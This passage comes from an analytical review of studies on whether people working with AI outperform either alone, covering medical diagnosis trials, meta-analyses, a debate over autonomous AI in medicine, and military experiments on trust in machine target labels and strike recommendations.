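When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if the assistant was running but hidden from them. The doctors would therefore have made many of these errors anyway. The difference suggests automation bias but was not statistically significant. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of skin conditions, also examined how 46 physicians responded when some of the model's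 answers were wrong.

Language models should help with rare diseases, since no physician can remember thousands of them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first on their own and then with a model's suggestions. The gaps between specialists and less experienced doctors disappeared after they saw the suggestions, but some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the same cases.

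In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report their randomised trial of RaDaR, a model they had trained for this purpose. Seventy-six physicians from 28 hospitals completed the trial, each diagnosing five cases. They diagnosed 12% or 13% of the cases correctly before receiving any help, 28.0% with an internet search, and 49.4% with a search and RaDaR. Adding RaDaR to the search left the time taken about the same.

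The physicians using RaDaR also became overconfident. They had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% for physicians who had only searched the internet. About half of the diagnoses with RaDaR were still wrong, and a physician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has little reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

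## What the medical cases share and where they differ

Most of the medical studies fit into one table. Scores are percentages and higher is better, unless otherwise noted. Each study used its own measure and cases, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the two breast screening trials, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, "human alone" means two radiologists.

| Study and task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Result |
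| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lehman's study of CAD in American clinics, sensitivity | 87.3 | Not measured | 85.3 | Neither |
| Toronto test of CAD, experienced readers, sensitivity / specificity | 79 / 73 | 94 / 39 | 80 / 72 | Neither |
| MASAI, sensitivity | 73.8 | Not measured | 80.5 | Augmentation, synergy untested |
| ScreenTrustCAD, cancers found | 250 | 246 | 261 | Synergy, but with more recalls than AI alone |
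| Agarwal's chest X-rays, average gap from the panel (lower is better) | 0.226 | More accurate than 78% of radiologists | 0.229 | Neither |
| Commercial program for chest X-rays, AUC | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.886 | Probable synergy |
| Prostate MRI, one radiologist | 63.2 | 69.3 | 66.2 | Augmentation |
| Prostate MRI, vote of eight radiologists | 68.0 | 69.3 | 73.3 | Augmentation, synergy unproven |
| Tschandl's skin lesions, one person | 63.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 | Augmentation |
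| Tschandl's skin lesions, group | 73.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | Synergy |
| Jabbour's vignettes of respiratory failure | 73 | Not measured | 76, or 62 with a biased model | Augmentation, or harm |
| Goh's diagnosis trial | 74 | 92 | 76 | Neither shown |
| Goh's management trial | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | Augmentation |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75 | 87 | 82 or 85 | Augmentation |
| Qazi's AI-trained physicians, diagnosis | 43 | About 82.5 | 71 | Augmentation |
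| Medical students, joint and immune diseases | 32.4 | Below 77.5 | 77.5 | Possible synergy |
| Zöller's vignettes, one physician pooled with one model | Usually lowest | Usually second | Highest | Synergy |

When one clinician saw the AI's output and then gave the final answer, the result was usually augmentation or no improvement. The two exceptions were the commercial chest X-ray program and the medical students, and in both cases the score for AI alone is questionable. The evidence for synergy is stronger where people and the AI answered separately and a formula or fixed procedure combined their answers.

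The mixture of measures is typical of this research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently across types of task. Most of the studies dealt with interpreting diagnostic tests, and fewer with screening, triage or treatment.

### The pooled result from 106 experiments

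Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores among participants. If scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of about 2 points.

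| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

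People did clearly better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI helped people, so the benefit of assistance may be somewhat exaggerated. They found no signs of this bias in the comparison with the better of the two alone.

Whether the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence made no significant difference on average. That agrees with the small effect of heat maps in Jabbour's study, but not with the skin-lesion study, where the AI's probabilities for all seven categories helped a great deal.

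The results differed greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of human or AI alone was not due to sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

The pooled result also comes mainly from work outside medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) puts the number of medical experiments at 20 or more out of the 106. Many of the others used crowdworkers or students, on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. The search for studies ended in mid-2023, before any of the language-model trials in the table. The pooled result isn't fully independent of the table, since Tschandl's skin-lesion study is one of the 106.

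### A benchmark chosen afterwards

We can tell whether the human or the AI is better only after testing both. Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier experiments that show why this matters. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
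| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the two tasks, the AI alone averaged 73%, people alone averaged 68%, and people with the AI averaged 79.5%. Someone who knew in advance to use the AI for the reviews and people for the birds would have averaged 77%. Assistance therefore had the highest average, even though on one task it did worse than the better of the two working alone.

A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by testing the program and its own doctors on past cases. But whichever does better on those cases may not do better next year, with new patients or a new scanner. A smaller problem is that when a doctor and a program are equally accurate, one will usually score higher by luck, so using the higher score as the benchmark sets it slightly too high.

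Average accuracy also barely reflects rare errors, and preventing them is one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved. A referee for *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the study, raised this objection in the released *Peer Review Information*, and argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear such errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published version that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

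That objection to the measure is fair, but it is not evidence that people catch the rare errors. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, wrong reassurance from the AI led radiologists to miss cancers that they almost always found unaided. By contrast, Everett and colleagues found that their system mainly raised clinicians' worst scores, and the number of cases with full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose from 61 to 88 out of 146.

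### Pooled results in medicine

Reviews confined to medicine have similar but less precise results. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction*, pooled 36 studies of medical images. Sensitivity with AI was 1.12 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.14), and specificity was unchanged. These figures measure augmentation and don't show how AI performs alone.

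Peng Liu and colleagues did consider AI alone, in a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies. According to the abstract, which the retired family doctor Richard Fitton (2025) posted on a health forum, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely do better than the better of the two alone. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones.

Few studies compare clinicians with and without a language model, so there is very little to pool. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies making this comparison up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that met their criteria.

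Only two of the ten studies contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. At the lower end, clinicians with a model would be right less than a tenth as often. The upper end is impossible if unaided clinicians are right more than about 3% of the time. Two studies provide almost no basis for estimating how much results vary, so the interval is almost uninformative.

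Combined scores on diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12) when clinicians used a model, an estimate that also comes from two studies. The rise is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The three studies that measured time found no overall difference. In studies that tested clinicians alone, clinicians with a model, and the model alone, clinicians with a model did not consistently do better than the model alone. Models improved the quality of clinical documents, but roughly 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors.

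### Whether the human or the AI is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that relative strength matters because people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. It also matters because a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

This accounts for much of the table. The AI alone scored higher than the unassisted clinicians, and the assisted score fell between the two, for the single prostate radiologist, the single skin-lesion reader, the physicians in the management trial, both groups of clinicians in Everett's trial and Qazi's physicians in Pakistan.

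The relative strength of the human and the AI does not explain the CAD results. Radiologists were much better judges of a mammogram than software that marked most healthy women, yet they gained almost nothing from using it, although Vaccaro's average for a stronger human would suggest a clear improvement. Relative strength also doesn't explain why stronger AI helped so little in Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment and Goh's diagnosis trial. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average gain over the unaided human of 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) when the AI was stronger, which is larger than the gain in their whole sample.

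In the skin-lesion groups and Zöller's pooled diagnoses, the AI was usually stronger than the doctors, but the combination still did better than the AI alone. So a stronger AI does not rule out synergy, although it usually seems to when one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision.

### Whether the human knows something the AI does not

A doctor who has examined the patient can correct a program that has seen only the image, and some recalls in MASAI followed a symptom the woman had reported. But in most of the language-model trials, where physician and model read the same vignette, the physicians did not improve on the model.

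Agarwal's experiment is the best test because it varied whether radiologists saw the patient's history. Those who saw it knew things the program did not, but on average they still gained nothing from the AI.

Two studies found synergy even though the people and the AI worked from the same material. Tschandl's participants judged the same images as the program, and Zöller's physicians diagnosed the same written cases as the models. The Max Planck Society attributes Zöller's result to people and AI making different errors.

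A doctor's training and experience could loosely count as information the AI lacks. But making different errors from the AI helps a doctor outperform it only if the doctor can tell which of them is right. In the first phase of the prostate experiment, the radiologist was right in 72 of the 181 initial disagreements with the AI. Radiologists who could identify those 72 cases would have easily outperformed the AI, but they could not, and they performed worse than it did.

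### Whether the two judge separately

People can't copy the AI's errors if they judge each case separately from it. ScreenTrustCAD, the skin-lesion groups and Zöller's pooled diagnoses all kept human and AI judgements separate, and they are the best evidence of synergy in the table.

But many clinicians judged separately and gained little, including the radiologists who used CAD and those in the prostate experiment. In Everett's trial, answering before seeing the AI's opinion did not help. The radiologists in MASAI found far more cancers even though they knew the AI's score from the start. Across the 52 clinical studies, Liu's team found that clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

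The difference may be due to what happens after the separate judgements. In the prostate study, radiologists who had already committed to an answer also decided whether to change it, and seldom did. Zöller's study and ScreenTrustCAD did not rely on people voluntarily giving up their first judgement. In Zöller's study a formula determined the final answer, and in ScreenTrustCAD a high AI score sent the mammogram to a meeting whether or not the radiologists agreed.

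This explanation seems the most promising, but some of the evidence for it may reflect the benefit of extra people, since Tschandl's combination averaged several people and ScreenTrustCAD called in more radiologists to settle doubtful cases. Only Zöller's study shows a formula improving on the AI with input from a single physician. In the Dutch mammography experiment, a formula helped the radiologists but not the non-radiologists. A bad rule does not help, as in the German simulation that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

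### Emanuel's case for AI alone

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors say they think AI alone will outperform AI-aided physicians at work that consists of thinking. They name five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They were answering the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided physicians to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

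They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at these tasks, and that the models will improve further while physicians lose skill. Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they argue, letting a person overrule it makes the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

For the claim about models, they cite newer systems than the GPT-4 of the randomised trials. Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main results:

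- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.
- In 159 simulated consultations, Google's conversational system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Physicians who judged the consultations also rated its history-taking favourably more often, 85% against 50%.
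- Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, and spent 19.1% less per case. The physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet.
- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under a physician's usual care took more than 56.

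The insulin trial involved real patients, but its result may be due more to how often doses were reviewed than to better judgement. The diagnostic gaps are too large for the physicians' lack of reference material to explain entirely.

None of these results, as the two outlets describe them, covers physicians who could use the model. They support the claim that AI does better than unaided physicians, but don't show whether it does better than aided ones. For the comparison with aided physicians, Emanuel and colleagues rely on Vaccaro's figure of −0.54, Liu's review of 52 clinical studies and Goh's diagnosis trial. They also cite evidence that people, especially experts, distrust algorithms. In an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), Emanuel says that a doctor who corrects an AI that is right 99.9% of the time is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

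That is sound for a doctor who cannot tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. But in over 95% of the experiments behind Vaccaro's figure, a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87) is too imprecise to show a gain or a loss. The results are evidence against giving an aided physician the final decision, but not against every way of combining physicians and AI, as Zöller's pooled diagnoses show.

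epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and humans work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Breast screening fits that well. So, in part, does the view of the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, who considers more accurate reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and points to randomised trials. But radiology is not uniform. In the chest X-ray and prostate experiments AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and collaboration did poorly, as the general argument would lead one to expect.

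Emanuel and colleagues also treat older models inconsistently. They dismiss a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they keep Goh's trial, which used GPT-4, also an old model.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's thesis plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. If he is right, that is a reason to discount those essays too. In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla again argues against doctors always having the final say, and discloses that doctors supervise AI assistants at the start-up his son co-founded.

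### The replies

The most common objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes and simulated patients. Southwick quotes Topol's comment that AI's superiority therefore "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that trials in real clinics are scarce, and says this is because hospitals cannot easily run them without rules for approval, liability and payment.

Goh and colleagues had already warned that clinicians do much of the work before a vignette reaches the model. An unsigned comment under Prasad's post adds that this leaves the physician in the study with nothing to correct. In a clinic, the physician may be the only one trying to establish what is true. If so, vignettes remove the information that could let a physician improve on the model, and their results cannot show what would happen without that preparation. AMIE partly addresses this problem by questioning its patients,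 but those patients were simulated.

Another objection concerns scoring. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the 2026 *Science* paper on OpenAI's o1, allenlimd points out that the management score gave credit for each of 22 items but did not penalize unnecessary or wrong tests. Goh's management trial had the same weakness, although GPT-4's benefit there remained after adjusting for response length.

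Comparisons on actual patients also have problems. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses one that used virtual urgent-care visits. The visits were mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, yet the AI's confidence was too low for a recommendation in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged which recommendations were right also knew the source of each one.

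Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, adds that better performance of a task does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial did not test AI alone, because clinicians were still in charge, but it is a reason not to treat scores for diagnosis or documentation as measures of health.

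In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replies that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine and that physicians have to stay in the loop. He may be right about what medicine is, but he doesn't address the claim about accuracy.

*Beyond autonomy*, a commentary published in a radiology journal in April 2026, before the JAMA essay, makes a fuller case for keeping physicians. It argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors. It notes that AMIE worked only in text, with unlimited time and no responsibility for a patient. It proposes giving AI narrow, low-risk tasks, such as reporting clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and leaving complicated decisions to people with AI support.

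That division of labour resembles decision referral in breast screening, and the evidence for it is reasonable. The commentary has weaker evidence for doctors and AI working as teammates. Its best examples are programs that write up consultations or assemble records for a cancer meeting. These save doctors time, but they are not evidence that doctors improve on an AI's diagnosis. The commentary also cites an experiment in which a group of AI programs, each the best at its own part of a diagnosis, scored 67.7%, while a better integrated group of weaker programs scored 77.4%. That is a good reason to test whole systems, including a physician working with an AI, instead of their parts.

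## Experiments in which soldiers decide whether to shoot with machine labels

Military researchers have also studied what people do with a machine's output, but in far fewer experiments. They usually wrote the output themselves instead of using a working classifier. This let them control the machine's errors, as in the planted-error studies of doctors, but the experiments show little about how accurate a real targeting program would be.

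### Australian cadets at a remote weapon

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner covering a reconnaissance patrol with a remote-controlled weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders were to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent, and they were told in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

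Half of the clips showed someone in military or civilian clothes coming out of a cabin towards the patrol with a rifle or a camera. The others showed a man or a woman walking past with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a rifle or gun and not to shoot anyone with a camera or phone.

The researchers left some clips unlabelled and added boxes and labels to objects in the others, in the style of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects in video. Some of the labels were correct and others were wrong.

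Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage. Labels had no visible effect on their decisions, and the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see for labels to matter, so they showed darker, blurred footage to another 27 cadets. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, give the percentage of correct decisions in each round:

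| Labels on screen | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 78.6 | 69.4 |
| None | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Wrong | 75.9 | 72.2 |

(They present these as results for the cabin scene alone. But the figures average to their totals for both scenes, and accuracy in the cabin scene was much lower, so they almost certainly cover all the clips.)

If each cadet saw four clips of each kind, as the balanced design implies, cadets made about 245 correct decisions with correct labels, 241 with no labels and 242 with wrong labels over the two rounds, out of 324 decisions in each condition. In the blurred round, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, which must be chance.

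### The camera that looked like a weapon

Most of the cadets' mistakes were shots at unarmed people. In the clear round, 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct, compared with 68.9% of decisions to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead take these figures as the cadets' accuracy on clips where holding fire was right and on clips where shooting was right, and conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. That reading can't be correct if half of the clips called for each decision, because overall accuracy would then be 82.5%, the average of the two figures, but it was 77.6%.

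Their statistical model also suggests that cadets shot too often. It estimates that in clear footage, cadets shot 94% of people in military clothing who had a rifle and 68% of those who had a camera when the labels on screen were wrong. In blurred footage, the estimates were 87% and 80%. The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in the field.

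There is no sign that correct labels prevented these shots, although they could have prevented many of them. The estimated chance that a soldier would spare the person with the camera was similar whether the label was right or wrong.

The model is a logistic regression. It starts from the average odds of a correct decision for the scene and multiplies them by a factor for each feature of the clip: the object, the clothing or gender, and the labels. A factor of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Replacing the rifle with the camera in the clear footage divided the odds by about 31, taking them from roughly 15 to 1 down to 1 to 2. The model also accounts for each cadet making several decisions, since a cautious cadet tends to be cautious in every clip.

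For correct labels in that scene, the estimated factor was 1 relative to the average of the three label conditions. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.66 to 1.5. If a cadet had an even chance of deciding correctly, correct labels could have changed that chance to between 40% and 60%. A change of 10 percentage points would be large for a decision to kill someone, and this experiment could have missed it.

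The model also estimates a single effect of the labels for each scene, so it cannot show whether the labels mattered more when the object was the confusing camera than when it was an obvious rifle.

### Why the cadets had reason to ignore the labels

The labels are a bigger problem for this null result than the small sample. About half of them were wrong, so they gave almost no information about whether someone was armed. Without labels, the cadets were right over three quarters of the time in the clear footage, so ignoring the labels was a good strategy.

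The researchers had also warned the cadets beforehand that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some cadets to disregard the labels entirely. Many cadets said afterwards that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that trust in AI is fragile. But the software made so many errors that the cadets' loss of trust was justified, unlike the automation neglect of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, who had a much better classifier.

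Dobos and colleagues also give a more general explanation, that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of such a preference from the effects of the warning and the bad labels. A better test would use labels that are usually right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest 80% reliability for future experiments.

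Some cadets thought the labels had influenced them. In the blurred round, they described the effect of correct labels as positive in 37.7% of answers and the effect of wrong labels as negative in 45.2%. But they usually felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and they were more confident in the blurred round, where they did worse.

The task was also easier than combat in some ways. Participants had to watch only one person and had plenty of time to look, and several cadets complained that nothing felt urgent. Only 4 of the 81 participants had combat experience and 10 had operated a remote weapon, while 68 had played shooting games. The result may not hold for an experienced gunner who has two seconds to decide, has been awake all night and has used a program for months without seeing it make a mistake.

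### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested cadets with advice that contradicted them more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, but not whether to shoot. They had a guide to three features, such as tail shape, and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After they answered, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and they could change their answer.

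The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether its advice was right. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

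When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Both estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They probably understate how much bad advice influenced people, because they seem to include cases where the person had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it.

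Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of that difference. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

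The study also reports a high rate of "algorithm aversion", in which people reject correct advice. The reported rate was 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are misleading because they seem to count everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, including those whose first answer was already right. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 trials, and only about half of the 516 can have involved correct advice. If all 229 were rejections, the cadets would have rejected nearly all the correct advice they received, which is hard to believe when their own first answers were usually right.

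Rejecting correct output can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether they described it as an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which would require the tested adviser to be more accurate. However, the researchers had randomised its accuracy, so it was right no more often than the other one. Giving more weight to a tested system is usually sensible, but the experiment shows that cadets rely on what they are told about a system, so they could be misled if its test results don't carry over to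 the battlefield.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It is by Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, and was published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Such a system analyses intelligence and recommends targets, and a person decides whether to approve a strike.

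*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. The paper's abstract, quoted in full by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion".

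The researchers also tested a version that gave participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports that the added detail eliminated the gap between the human officers and the system. According to the abstract, which is more cautious, the explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

It is unclear whether more approvals would be an improvement, because the reported outcome is whether participants approved a strike, not whether the target was lawful. An explanation that leads a hesitant officer to approve a strike corrects a mistake if the system's recommendation is right, but helps to kill the wrong person if the recommendation is wrong. Jabbour's study of explanations, by contrast, could compare clinicians' answers with a known diagnosis.

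The comparison with human officers has a related weakness. Suppose participants approved 70% of strikes based on human intelligence and 60% of those based on the system, and only half of the system's recommendations were sound. They would trust the system less than they trusted people, but still too much. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but a preference for human sources cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would require cases in which the machine is known to be wrong.

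Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often make this claim without evidence, but he stresses that his study is a single experiment with clear limitations.

Evidence from actual operations is inconclusive. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on each target it proposed. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept.

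The number of recommendations could also change how people respond. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. An officer who scrutinises a few strikes in an experiment may check the fiftieth target of the day less carefully.

### People who reversed decisions on random advice

The strongest evidence of overtrust comes from people outside the military. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked students and online volunteers to act as drone operators. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their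 decision.

When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, participants trusted a more humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

Random advice can make a person less accurate. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, a random adviser disagrees in half of the cases, and the person switches to the adviser's answer in 60% of those disagreements. Accuracy stays at 70% where the adviser agrees, but falls to 46% where it disagrees, because the person abandons many more right answers than wrong ones. Overall accuracy is 58%, which is 12 points worse than the person alone but still better than the adviser, which is right half of the time.

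Holbrook's participants had also been told that the advice could be wrong, so a warning alone is unlikely to explain why the Australian cadets ignored their labels. A bigger difference is that the cadets could check a label by looking at the person on the screen for many seconds, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of an image they had glimpsed. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by accepting an opinion if they believe it contains any information. The experiments also used different people and different kinds of advice, so this explanation remains untested, and nobody has shown that soldiers would resist the robot or that students would ignore the labels.

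### Older experiments with a known reliability

Research on combat identification, which means telling friend from enemy, began long before current AI. Armies developed devices to reduce friendly fire. These send a signal to a possible target, and a friendly soldier or vehicle with the right equipment replies. Researchers who simulate such a device can set how often it is right, so they know how accurate the machine is alone.

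In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues had 91 college students look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain. Students worked with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At all three accuracy levels, students relied on the aid when it was wrong (misuse) more often than they rejected it when it was right (disuse).

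That pattern alone doesn't show whether the students did worse than the aid, because a less reliable aid leaves more errors to correct. If the aid is right 60% of the time, a student who corrects half of its errors gains 20 percentage points, and would have to overrule a third of its right answers to lose that gain. If the aid is right 90% of the time, correcting half of its errors gains only 5 points, which the student would lose by overruling one right answer in 18.

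Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. Their simulated device identified friendly soldiers with working transponders and labelled everyone else "unknown", so an unknown target could be an enemy or a friendly soldier whose equipment had failed. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot, both without the aid and with it at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level.

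The right response to "unknown" depends on what share of unknown targets are enemies. If 80% are, the odds that a target is an enemy are 4 to 1. Suppose the soldier then sees a helmet outline that is twice as likely for a friend as for an enemy. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and the target is still probably an enemy. If only 60% of unknown targets are enemies, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall to 0.75 to 1, so the target is probably a friend. The same helmet should lead to different decisions in the two cases, and a soldier who doesn't know the device's reliability can't tell which decision is right.

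Participants who knew the classifier's reliability adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not. Disclosing reliability is more useful than the general warning in the Australian experiment, because people learn how far to trust the output as well as that it can be wrong. But the evidence is modest, with only 12 people in each group, and a real army may not know how reliable its classifier will be against a new enemy who is trying to deceive it.

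### Soldier with machine against machine alone

The table shows how far each experiment allows a comparison with the machine alone.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy of the machine alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dobos and colleagues, shooting | 81 Australian officer cadets | Not reported, but about 50% of labelled clips by design |
| Kahn and colleagues, aircraft | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | Not reported, but about 50% by design |
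| *Black Box Warfare*, approving strikes | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | None reported |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone strikes | Students and online volunteers | About 50%, because the advice was random |
| Dzindolet and colleagues, camouflaged soldiers | 91 college students | About 90%, 75% or 60% |
| Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, friend or enemy | 24 participants | Set by the researchers |

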